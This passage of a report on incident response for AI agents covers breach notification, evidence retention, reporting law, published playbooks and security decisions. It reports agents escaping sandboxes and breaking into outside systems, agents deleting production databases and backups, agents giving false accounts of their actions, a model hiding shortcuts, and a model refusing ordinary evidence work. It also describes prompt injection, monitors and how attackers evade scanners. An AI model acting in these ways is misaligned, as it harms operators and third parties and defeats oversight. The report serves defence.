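The Medicare case also shows how the response to a warning can be delayed after it arrives. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that the government released in November. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for security tip-offs from the public that staff checked once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and began to assess it. They started checking whether the flaw was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, the first entries would have been due for deletion two days later.

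The email described a "security vulnerability", although it also reported an intrusion. The distinction affects how quickly a team reacts, because it can test a potential flaw later but needs to save the logs immediately after a break-in. An AI developer's notice should therefore begin by stating that its agent gained access, then list the time, the network addresses, the accounts the agent used and everything it copied or wrote.

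The recipient still has to check the notice. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to IT-Online, OpenAI's list of what the model had retrieved included them by 28 September. An agency that trusted the email might have left those passwords in place for another 18 days. Once a notice looks genuine, it is safer to immediately change any password the agent could have read.

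A company that receives such a notice should first suspend automatic log deletion, which costs almost nothing if the message is a hoax. Routinely keeping logs for a year would have covered all four incidents in the table. At the volumes estimated earlier for a million sessions a month, a year of logs would take up about 120 gigabytes as short entries or 2.4 terabytes as full trajectories.

### Records that vendors hold

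A company that runs its own agent on its own servers can keep everything it needs to reconstruct what the agent did, but most companies rent at least part of the system.

| Party | What it usually holds |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The exact model version, server settings, verdicts of its own monitors, and sometimes stored prompts and outputs |
| Agent vendor | The harness log, standing instructions and memory |
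| Company using the agent | Logs of its own logins, mail, files and payments |

One firm may fill the first two roles. If the company bought the agent through a reseller, it may have no contract with the model provider. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop said that such buying channels can limit access to information during an incident, and called for audit rights, notification clauses and commitments on evidence.

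These commitments must be specific to be useful during an incident. A good contract names the records in the table of evidence above, how long the vendor keeps them, their format, and how many hours the vendor has to hand them over. It lets the customer order the vendor to stop deleting records, and it lists a contact on each side who answers at night. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial firms to write some of this into contracts, including help from the technology supplier during an incident.

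A vendor's monitoring may detect a problem before the customer does. OpenAI offers monitoring that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says that a flag means the actions need review but does not establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The customer therefore needs the trajectory behind the flag.

When a vendor causes the harm, the customer depends on evidence from a company with an interest in the result. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its cybersecurity incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of the US Congress asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings, and criticised Anthropic for not supplying information they had already requested.

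### Evidence against privacy

The fullest record of an agent's work is also the most sensitive, because it contains whatever the agent read. That might be bank details for an invoice agent, or sick notes and complaints for an assistant in a human resources department. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose. Stored trajectories are also a tempting target for attackers, since they may include passwords the agent came across.

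Deleting names and numbers from logs before storing them protects people's privacy but can destroy evidence, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a name field. Some vendors will agree not to store prompts and outputs. A customer that chooses this for privacy and keeps no copies of its own will have no text to investigate.

A company can instead keep brief records for longer than detailed ones. Short entries for each tool call contain little personal data, so the company can keep them for a year. It can keep full trajectories in an encrypted store that two people must open together, with a separate key for each month, and destroy old keys to make those months' text unreadable. Before destroying a key, it can save a fingerprint of every document the agent read that month. At 32 bytes per fingerprint and ten documents per session, the fingerprints for a million sessions take up 320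 megabytes.

If a hostile invoice turns up in another mailbox, handlers can compute its fingerprint to find which sessions read an identical copy. The match fails if a single character differs, so fingerprints help establish the scope of an incident but can't replace the stored text. CoSAI advises setting such retention goals when designing the system, which is also the time to consult data protection staff.

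### Who has to be told

If the invoice agent has paid a thief and emailed the customer list to a stranger, its operator should call the bank first, because the bank may still be able to stop the payment. The real supplier needs to know that somebody is using its name. The customers on the list should be told because they may be at risk of fraud, and the agent's vendor because its other clients may have the same problem. If the agent entered somebody else's system, the system's owner should be told within hours, while the logs still exist.

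Companies also have legal duties towards authorities. CoSAI lists many of the rules and advises companies to consult a lawyer, because a single incident can fall under several of them. The main deadlines are as follows.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Organisations responsible for the personal data in a breach | The data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
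| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72, and a final report within a month of that notice |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| HIPAA (US) | Health providers, health insurers and their contractors | Patients within 60 days of discovery |
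| Securities rules (US) | Listed companies | Four business days after judging an incident material |
| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | 72 hours, once CISA's implementing rule is in force |

Services Australia is not subject to the GDPR or NIS2, but its case shows how tight their reporting deadlines are. If the deadlines ran from the moment an email arrived, leaving it unread for 36 hours would use up half of the GDPR's 72 hours and exceed the 24 hours under NIS2.

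The European rules apply whether or not there was an attacker. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so the emailed customer list counts whether a hidden sentence caused it or the agent acted on its own. NIS2 requires an early indication of whether anyone suspects a malicious act. The GDPR lets a company send its information in stages, which suits agent incidents because handlers may need weeks to find out whether hostile text was involved. A vendor that processes personal data for the company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay.

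Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers harm even when no data is involved. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, must report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes, so a hurried update could break the rule. The Act also requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, about twice the 90 days that TechRadar describes.

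Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 and most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A provider should have its lawyers confirm which date applies to its system. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk. Centrum.cz points out that a language model outside both the high-risk and systemic-risk categories has no automatic duty to report, so Anthropic's delay over the police tip might not have broken the Act.

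### What voluntary reporting adds

Most of these laws impose duties on the organisation whose data or service was affected. A developer whose agent breaks into a stranger's server may have no clear duty to tell the owner. NIST, NSA and CISA advise doing so, but their advice is voluntary. In *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, Hashim (2026) considers OpenAI's failure to tell Australia more serious than the intrusion.

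OpenAI acknowledged in September that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases that don't look like security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE. On 16 September it published a framework with six reports. The Medicare intrusion was not among them, although the company had known about it for over a month. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. If the victim hasn't yet closed the hole, that is a good reason both to delay publication and to tell the victim immediately.

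Public collections of incident reports help other companies learn from such cases. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Medicare portal, number 1707, but it relies on officials' statements and describes what the agent "reportedly" did. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a compulsory repository under US federal oversight, which would collect first-hand reports that investigators can check. The proposal is modelled on aviation, where reports cover the whole journey and staff can submit them without giving their names. Turri also suggests registering AI systems before anything goes wrong, so that investigators can link an incident to the system's earlier history. A bill introduced by Senator Edward Markey in September would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

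Companies that use agents can contribute information that developers lack. According to a TechRadar article, a developer can see which calls its agent made, but only the company that owns the receiving system can see what those calls did. Reports of near-misses are especially useful because near-misses are more common than disasters and less embarrassing to publish. A report should include the number of sessions as well as the number of near-misses, since three in a thousand sessions would be alarming and three in ten million might not be.

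## What published playbooks cover, and whether agents need separate ones

Since October 2025, government agencies and industry groups have published several documents on incidents involving AI. Most are guidance that a security team would have to turn into steps before using it during an incident. CoSAI went further and wrote sample playbooks.

### Guidance for organisations that use AI

CoSAI released its framework on 27 October 2025 for CISOs, engineers, incident handlers, compliance staff and project managers. It covers language models, document search systems and agents, and sorts incidents into five groups: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. The deployment group includes prompt injection and "rogue agentic AI", which means an agent taking unexpected actions. CoSAI's example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The six sample playbooks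 cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two kinds of attack on an agent's memory, manipulated labels in a document search system, and the theft of cloud credentials, but none covers an agent that misbehaves on its own.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), published on 9 January, is written for executives, security teams and policymakers, and for small companies where the same few people run the computers and the security. The institute stresses that the book, which rates an AI system on two scales, is not a list of best practices. Observability is how well the organisation can see what the system is doing and why, and controllability is how well it can limit the harm when the system misbehaves. Staff who can observe a system but not control it can only watch the damage, while those who can control it but not observe it tend to switch off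 too much. For example, a company whose invoice agent runs on a vendor's servers could easily find that it can block the agent's payment account but can't tell which invoice caused the trouble, so it stops every payment.

The Institute presents its ideas as an extension of SP 800-61r3. It says that document organises incident response into four phases, but r3, published in 2025, replaced the four-phase cycle.

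OWASP has an incident response guide for generative AI. According to *Responding to AI Security Incidents*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, the guide describes AI-specific threats in detail and tells teams to repeat adversarial tests before fully redeploying a system.

The most cautious advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It deals mainly with prevention and groups risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

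One of its scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted account.

In August, ABC News reported that a person's AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of the unintended behaviour described in the joint guidance. The gym had not deployed the assistant, so a policy on the gym's own use of AI would not have prevented the incident.

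### Guidance for developers

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten practices, mainly for developers of highly capable agents. Two cover preparation, two detection, two response, one recovery and three reporting.

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in their set-up. They recommend single-use machines, a short list of permitted network destinations, and a monitored gateway for all permitted traffic. According to The National Law Review, training, evaluation or deployment should start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. After an incident, both people and models from a different family should verify the main facts.

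The recovery practice contains the most detailed published advice on restarting. Developers rebuild the model, its surrounding software and its tool settings from verified copies. They confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, then replay the recorded incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. The replay tests the controls only against that one sequence of actions.

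The agencies also ask for what they call training-safe recovery. If an agent misbehaves during training, the repair should not reinforce the behavior or make later misbehavior harder to detect. Google's small training run shows the danger, since the model came to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

The practices offer less help to companies harmed by another organization's agent. TechRadar points out that they call for developers to revoke only the credentials "under the organization's control", so if an agent steals a token for another company's system, that company has to cancel it. The article proposes ten alternative steps for such companies, including a search for new application permissions and published packages that the agent left behind.

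The ten practices are voluntary, though pressure to follow them may grow. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports that a week before the practices were published, a task force set up by President Trump warned developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately or face unspecified consequences.

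### Documents for larger emergencies, and NIST's unfinished work

CISA also has a playbook for cooperation between government, companies and foreign partners during AI security incidents. According to Cisco, which took part, CISA refined the playbook through a second tabletop exercise, in which participants including AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure talked through an imagined incident. It is one of the few documents in this area that people have tried out, but it covers cooperation and leaves each company to organise its own clean-up. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency plans for cases in which human oversight can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

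In November 2026, NIST published the results of its May workshop as Internal Report 8621. The report is a work plan for NIST and the people who help write its guidance, so incident handlers can't use it as a playbook. The planned update of SP 800-61 would cover attacks in Part A and might cover misuse and malfunction in a Part B. According to MeriTalk, NIST also plans guidance on incidents involving training data, models, autonomous agents, infrastructure and suppliers. None of this work has a deadline.

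In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) sketched two categories of incident for the workshop. The first, attacks on AI, includes prompt injection and model theft. The second, misuse and malfunction, includes reward hacking, invented facts, and criminals who use a model's intended functions for harm.

Raunak and Cihon proposed that work on the second category focus on harm to national security and public safety. An agent's payment to the wrong supplier would be unlikely to qualify. MeriTalk's November description of Part B doesn't include that limit, so the scope may have widened. Until NIST publishes a draft, a company can't be sure that Part B will cover an agent that pays its invoices.

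### CoSAI's prompt injection playbook, step by step

CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection is a workflow of ten nodes, written as a structured text file.

1. The start node leads directly to a scan. It doesn't provide for somebody reporting a problem, such as a supplier who calls about a missing payment.

2. Software called a prompt sanitizer scans user inputs, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for "known adversarial templates".

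3. A decision node asks whether the scan found an injection. If not, the workflow ends.

4. If the scan found one, the next node asks how it arrived. The choices are user input, web context and agent configuration.

5. For user input, the workflow suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompts.

6. For web context, it applies stricter checks to the retrieved documents, ranks them again or removes content.

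7. For agent configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.

8. All three branches then send an alert, with a record of the event, to the security operations team.

9. The workflow logs the incident in an internal register or the SIEM.

10. The workflow ends.

If the scanner has no match for the hidden sentence in a supplier's invoice, the workflow stops at the third node without an alert or a log entry. Every later step depends on a match, which an attacker can avoid by rewording the request.

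Suppose the scanner does recognise the sentence. Email is not one of the three entry routes, but a supplier's attachment is closest to a retrieved document, so the workflow goes to the sixth node and filters the text. The agent keeps running with all its permissions. No node checks whether it has already scheduled payments, saved the new account number in its memory or sent anything out. The security team gets its alert only after the filtering, and the playbook has no instruction to copy the original invoice beforehand.

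The playbook also requires a person to decide when to reactivate a suspended session or agent, but gives no criteria for that decision. CoSAI gives better general advice elsewhere in the framework, where it tells teams to try to reproduce the attack, run penetration tests, restore service in phases and get leaders' approval. The sample playbook also lacks severity criteria and a communication plan, both of which CoSAI expects a playbook to include.

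A software team couldn't load the sample file into a system that runs CACAO playbooks without changing it. The file's type, "incident-response", is not one of CACAO's eight playbook types. It uses "decision" steps where CACAO has "if" and "switch", and its actions contain no commands. The file works better as a diagram for people to discuss. CoSAI's playbook for detecting poisoned training data is closer to the standard, since it declares the CACAO version and includes a command for the scan.

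The sample playbook for memory attacks is a better starting point for agents. It monitors new memory entries for unusual changes of meaning, duplicates and suspicious links between ideas, not just for known phrases. It suspends access to the poisoned part of the memory, sends analysts a copy of the memory and the suspected attacker's queries, and has them confirm the attack before anyone deletes records. But it too ends after the log entry, without testing whether the cleaned agent still follows the planted idea.

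### How much of the advice anyone has tested

The next table compares published advice on context steering, non-deterministic execution and uninstructed action with the evidence for that advice. "Tested practice" means at least one document recommends the step and somebody has published results from testing or real use, whether good or bad. "Untested advice" means a document recommends the step without such results. "Nothing found" means neither CoSAI's response workflow nor the published accounts of the other documents contain a suitable step.

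| Stage | Context steering | Non-deterministic execution | Uninstructed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Tested practice: scan for hostile text, though adaptive attackers usually get past | Nothing found | Tested practice: monitor the model's reasoning, which reveals some misconduct but not all |
| Contain | Untested advice: suspend the session and disable tools | Tested practice: lower the temperature, which did not make coding agents steadier | Tested practice: halt runs automatically, as OpenAI does for its research jobs |
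| Eradicate | Untested advice: delete poisoned data and rebuild the document index | Nothing found | Untested advice: revoke credentials, rebuild environments and close hidden channels |
| Recover | Untested advice: try the attack again, then restore service in phases | Untested advice: validate against thresholds, with no number of runs | Untested advice: replay the incident against the new controls |
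| Report | Tested practice: publish an advisory and a CVE entry, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak | Nothing found | Untested advice: notify every affected party and share transcripts |

Some of these ratings are generous. CoSAI recommends lowering the temperature as emergency containment for simple language model systems, but the test that found no benefit from doing so used coding agents. OpenAI gives no usage figures for its halt, and the EchoLeak entry gave customers little to act on.

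None of the advice on eradication or recovery has been tested. Researchers can test a detector with a file of hostile texts, but to test a clean-up they must first compromise a working agent that has a memory, accounts, scheduled jobs and connections to other agents. Wang and colleagues did something similar, but only for ordinary servers. CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, which can show whether people know their roles but not whether hostile text has survived in an agent's memory.

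Published playbooks have the most gaps on non-deterministic execution, partly because it isn't a type of incident. It makes the results of other steps less certain, and playbooks organised by type of attack have no obvious place for it. CoSAI tells investigators to consider the non-deterministic nature of AI systems and to try to reproduce the attack, but it doesn't say how many attempts a retest needs.

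### The case for extending existing plans

The six agencies behind the joint guidance want organisations to manage AI security within their established cybersecurity frameworks instead of as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The Japan AI Safety Institute also says its approach extends existing incident response.

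The best argument for this position is that responders may not know in the first hour whether an AI caused the incident. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and only later trace it to the AI. When the bank reports a strange payment at night, the person on duty doesn't know whether a thief, a careless clerk or an agent caused it. Responders could start using a separate AI plan only after they had worked that out.

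Existing plans also settle who is in command, when to call the lawyers and who speaks to the press. In CoSAI's chart of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and must consult the legal department. An AI engineer, the only new role of the three, carries out the work. The principle of least privilege, which gives each account only the access its work requires, applies to an agent as it does to a backup program.

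A parallel process may also go unwatched, as happened at CISA in 2026 after keys to its internal cloud systems appeared in a public code repository. A researcher sent nine emails about the leak without an answer, and CISA learned of it only when a reporter asked, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The researcher had also tried CISA's reporting platform, which was for flaws affecting the wider community, not CISA's own. An extra mailbox or console for AI incidents could fail in the same way. CISA and its partners still recommend some separation. They advise software suppliers to keep vulnerability reports apart from customer support, where staff may overlook them.

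### The case for new playbooks

CISA's leak also provides some of the best evidence for writing new playbooks. The agency had published the US government's model playbooks in 2021, but it had none for an incident involving GitHub or its cloud systems, so staff lost time at the start writing one. Replacing the keys then took longer than expected because so many systems depended on them. The agency's general skill at incident response did not make up for the missing steps, and an incident involving an invoice agent raises more unfamiliar questions than a leaked key does.

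Supporters of new playbooks can also argue that AI incidents usually have different causes from the attacks that existing playbooks cover. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, in which 95% did not involve an attacker. A playbook built around an intruder would fit only about eight of them. The sample depends on what the media reported, so it probably misses quiet attacks, and its categories include discrimination and user error. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often today's agents misbehave, but it does show that attack playbooks would not have suited most AI failures that reached the public.

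Gartner analyst Craig Porter wants new playbooks with dedicated roles for internal and insider risk, threats from suppliers and external AI incidents. TechTarget reports that his main concern is speed, because an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. He also wants companies to set escalation rules in advance, based on technical and regulatory severity. NIST's warning that conventional response cycles "may fracture" supports his view.

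NIST has nevertheless chosen to update SP 800-61, and the ten practices build on the same document. Porter's playbooks could also be part of an existing incident response plan, as a ransomware playbook is. Much of the dispute over whether to extend existing guidance or write something new is therefore about what to call the result. Both sides would give on-duty staff steps for agents that they don't have now, so extending the guidance means more than adding "or AI agent" to a list of affected machines.

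### The case for treating an agent as an insider

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella proposed a different approach in an essay on 10 October 2026, arguing that companies should treat AI models as insider risks. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* explains his reasoning that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

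NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists the essay's seven principles. Several would be familiar to an auditor. No model should check its own work or give itself new permissions, every significant action should leave a record that the model can't alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The company using a model should decide what the model may do, whatever assurances the developer gives.

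Treating an agent like an insider suits incidents that an intrusion playbook handles badly. Security teams already investigate insiders without expecting a break-in or relying on the suspect's explanation. The approach also works when nobody knows whether hostile text was involved, because the company limits and records the agent's access the same way in either case. The joint guidance also compares an agent that an attacker has taken over to an insider.

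The comparison with employees has limits. Companies deter employees partly through the threat of dismissal or prosecution, which does not deter an invoice agent. The same model may also run in forty agents that all have the same weakness, whereas an employee who steals is one person. On the other hand, a company can pause an agent immediately without involving human resources, and can replay what it did. The six agencies caution that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

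Nadella also tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, which is more suspicion than most would apply to their staff. An employer that assumed this of every accountant couldn't run a finance department. His approach is closer to how a company would treat a contractor under constant supervision. Microsoft supplies AI models and infrastructure to corporate customers, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that they can contain a model they don't fully understand.

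### The case for keeping agents out of some jobs

David C advises against using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The decision whether to use a model at all comes before any playbook. The joint guidance is stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. It also suggests that organisations consider eliminating a low-value process before automating it.

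The argument is strongest for irreversible actions, such as sending medical records to a stranger. In support of it, David C notes that developers built databases into large numbers of websites before most of the sites were protected against SQL injection, and that better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. Companies that now put language models into most of their applications may repeat the pattern with a flaw that can't be completely fixed.

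Keeping agents out of sensitive jobs reduces the damage a company's own agents can do, but it doesn't protect the company from anyone else's, so it still needs a plan for agent incidents. Hugging Face and Services Australia suffered intrusions by agents that other organisations were running, and the gym's waiting list changed because of a customer's assistant. Employees may also connect assistants to company accounts without asking.

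### Which disagreements are about substance

The four positions are largely compatible. The joint guidance by itself recommends existing frameworks, compares a compromised agent to an insider, and restricts agents to low-risk work. A company could adopt all three ideas and still write a new playbook for its invoice agent.

Sources disagree about who should take charge when there is no attacker. Porter wants dedicated roles, and NIST may divide its guidance between attacks and malfunctions. The six agencies would keep AI incidents inside the ordinary security framework. If an agent makes wrong payments, the finance department knows which ones they are, the AI engineers know how the agent works, and the security team knows how to preserve evidence and revoke access. A company that waits until an incident to decide who is in charge will probably lose time, as OpenAI did in September when staff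 were unsure whether to stop a model that had escaped its sandbox.

Another concerns how much to stop. The three US agencies advise developers to shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that fixed responses can cause excessive downtime when staff can't see how far a problem extends. Suppose a company runs forty similar agents, pauses them all for half an hour at each alarm, and gets about ten false alarms for every real one. It loses roughly 200 hours of agent work to false alarms for each real incident. That loss is reasonable if the agents can move money, but not if they only summarise meetings. A developer testing a model with its safeguards removed has much stronger reasons to stop everything than a company whose customers are waiting for replies.

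The deepest disagreement is over whether an agent should do high-stakes work at all. Nadella accepts that companies give models access to sensitive data and mission-critical tasks, and wants those companies to build controls strong enough for that. The six agencies would not yet give agents those tasks. Under their advice, the invoice agent could match bills to purchase orders and draft the payments, but a clerk would approve each transfer. A better playbook can't settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how well the controls hold against a capable attacker and how much the company would lose when they fail.

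## What a chief information security officer could adopt

Many companies already use agents for more than the low-risk work that the six agencies recommend. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security managers, 70% of whom let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A CISO at such a company has to protect agents that are already in use.

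### How prepared companies are

Managers sound more confident about broad questions of control than about narrow ones. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a similar pattern among IT leaders surveyed by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. Nine in ten said they could root out a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could measure its impact within minutes. A team may find the agent quickly and then need a day to work out what it changed, which is expensive if the agent makes payments.

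The research firm EMA surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, another security vendor. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 32% could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours. Seven organisations usually learned of such actions first from a customer or partner. The 32% would have a margin of error of about six points if the sample were random, but samples in surveys like this rarely are.

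SimSpace, which runs simulated attacks for security teams, found that almost 80% of the security leaders it polled were highly confident in their "agentic cybersecurity capabilities" (SC Media, *Hastily deployed agentic security is not the answer to enterprise cyber threats*). Teams of similar maturity scored 30% for readiness in its test environment. The poll and the test covered different people, and the confidence seems to concern AI as a defensive tool. The gap is a reason to distrust self-assessment, but it doesn't measure how well teams handle an agent that misbehaves.

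All these vendors profit if customers feel unprepared. The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit industry body, but Token Security commissioned its January 2026 survey of 418 professionals. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that 68% of respondents were confident they could monitor their agents. In a Harris Poll survey that WitnessAI (2026) published to promote its security software, 18% of senior managers said their security team had listed and approved every agent. The admissions of unknown agents are probably more reliable than the incident counts, since managers have little reason to invent an unknown agent, while a vendor can raise the incident count by defining "incident" broadly.

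### Seven decisions

The costs below are rough guesses for a company with five agents that can move money, delete data or write to outsiders.

| Decision | Rough cost | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of agents | Two days at first, then a few hours a month | Moderate: surveys report many unknown agents, but the time a list saves is a guess |
| Restrict agents that both read outside text and take consequential actions | Several days of engineering per agent, and some tasks stay manual | Strong: limits in ordinary code stopped most attacks that got past the model |
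| Write down a tolerable failure rate | Hundreds or thousands of test runs after each change of model | Strong for the arithmetic, weak for the estimate of how often attackers will try |
| Name who may stop each agent, and on what evidence | One meeting, and some work lost to false alarms | Moderate: confusion over authority prolonged OpenAI's incident in September |
| Agree notice and records with vendors | Legal work at renewal, and perhaps a higher price | Moderate: several organisations heard months late about intrusions in 2026 |
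| Keep logs where the agent can't reach them | A few days to set up, then cheap storage | Strong: agents have given false accounts of their own actions |
| Run drills | About 60 staff hours a year | Weak: organisers have published lessons, but little about response times |

### Before an agent goes live

A chief information security officer could keep an inventory that lists each agent's responsible manager, model and version, accounts and permissions, and the data it reads. Incident responders need this list within minutes, for instance to find out which other agents read the same saved notes as the affected agent. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026) suggests also recording the business function behind each account, so that whoever revokes a key knows what will stop working.

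A complete list of agents can take months to compile, and Raghu Nandakumara of the security firm Illumio told Help Net Security that companies needn't start with one. SC Media suggests a manual list of the agents that touch high-consequence work, and Saul advises beginning with a single system. The Cloud Security Alliance's respondents most often found unknown agents in internal scripts, language model platforms and business software with built-in automation, so a search could begin there. Each entry should also have an end date, because a forgotten agent keeps its permissions and only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

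The list is good enough if staff can trace any key an agent is using to the person who authorised the key. SC Media's target for this is two minutes.

If an agent reads outsiders' text and can also make payments, delete data or send messages, a program should check each consequential action or a named person should approve it. An agent that reads such text but can only write drafts may work freely. An agent that acts only on trusted text still needs limits in ordinary code, because it can cause harm without an attacker, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a database.

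About half of the Cloud Security Alliance's survey respondents already have a policy under which agents act alone on low-risk tasks and people review the others, but only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software firm Dariel, told IT-Online that the workflow, not the prompt, should enforce important approvals.

For an invoice agent, the rule has to cover changes to the supplier register as well as payments, because a program that pays only registered accounts offers no protection if the agent can edit the register.

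The tolerable failure rate follows from the loss that the company is willing to accept. If B is the acceptable loss per year, N the number of hostile invoices expected, L the average loss when one succeeds, and s the share of bad payments that later checks stop, the attack success rate p must satisfy:

p ≤ B / (N × L × (1 − s))

Suppose the company expects 200 hostile invoices a year, would lose $20,000 on each one that succeeds and accepts an expected annual loss of $4,000. Without later checks, the agent's failure rate p must be at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure to show. If a clerk phones the supplier before the first payment to any new account, and this stops 90% of bad payments, p can be as high as 1%, which takes about 300 runs to show. The phone call reduces the testing needed by more than a better model would. The expected number of hostile invoices,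 N, is the least reliable figure because thieves will send more once one has worked, so the company should estimate it on the high side.

### Before anything goes wrong

A company should decide in advance how it will stop each agent, to avoid the confusion that delayed OpenAI's shutdown in September. Saul recommends a decision tree for each AI system that shows the ways to stop it, what each would cost the business, and who may accept that cost. Without one, incident handlers improvise, and Saul warns that their attempts to contain an incident can do more damage than the attacker.

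For the invoice agent, the tree could fit on a page. The analyst on duty may pause the agent for up to four hours on one strong signal, such as a login with a decoy password or a change of bank details that no clerk has confirmed. The head of finance must approve a longer pause. The agent also pauses automatically if its monitor fails, because the three US agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. There is little to copy for emergencies that reach beyond one company. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in developers' safety frameworks for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

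A chief information security officer could limit the time each agent spends mistakenly paused to, for example, eight hours a month. This is more realistic than Slankamenac's suggestion that leaders accept an error rate of one or two per cent for automatic security actions, because ten in eleven alerts about agents may be false even with a good detector.

An investigation can also last longer than any pause in the agent's work. Brennen, of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, says that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before it goes live. If the agent handles 120 invoices a day and a clerk needs four minutes for each, the plan has to include eight hours of a clerk's time every day. A company without that clerk will be tempted to restart the agent too early.

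Some failures happen too fast for anyone to work through a decision tree. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* describes the PocketOS case, in which an agent deleted a large production database and its backups in nine seconds. Only tighter permissions would help in such cases.

Besides access to records, vendor contracts should require advance notice of model changes and, if possible, let the customer keep the old version until it has repeated its tests. The vendor should also promise to report within a fixed number of hours if one of its agents, including one in its own experiments, enters the customer's systems. The customer needs a published address for such warnings that staff monitor day and night. A self-check from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, includes the risk that the model provider might refuse to process evidence during an incident.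 Claude Opus 4.7 did this with a self-spreading package, so the company should have a second model ready. Small customers can rarely negotiate terms, but they can compare them before buying.

Saul recommends keeping logs for at least as long as the company usually takes to detect an incident, though a full year is safer. Saul also recommends a reference card that lists the right log and a ready-made search for each question an investigator might ask. The company's lawyers should settle how this evidence fits with privacy rules and with court orders to preserve documents. National Law Review advises doing so before an incident.

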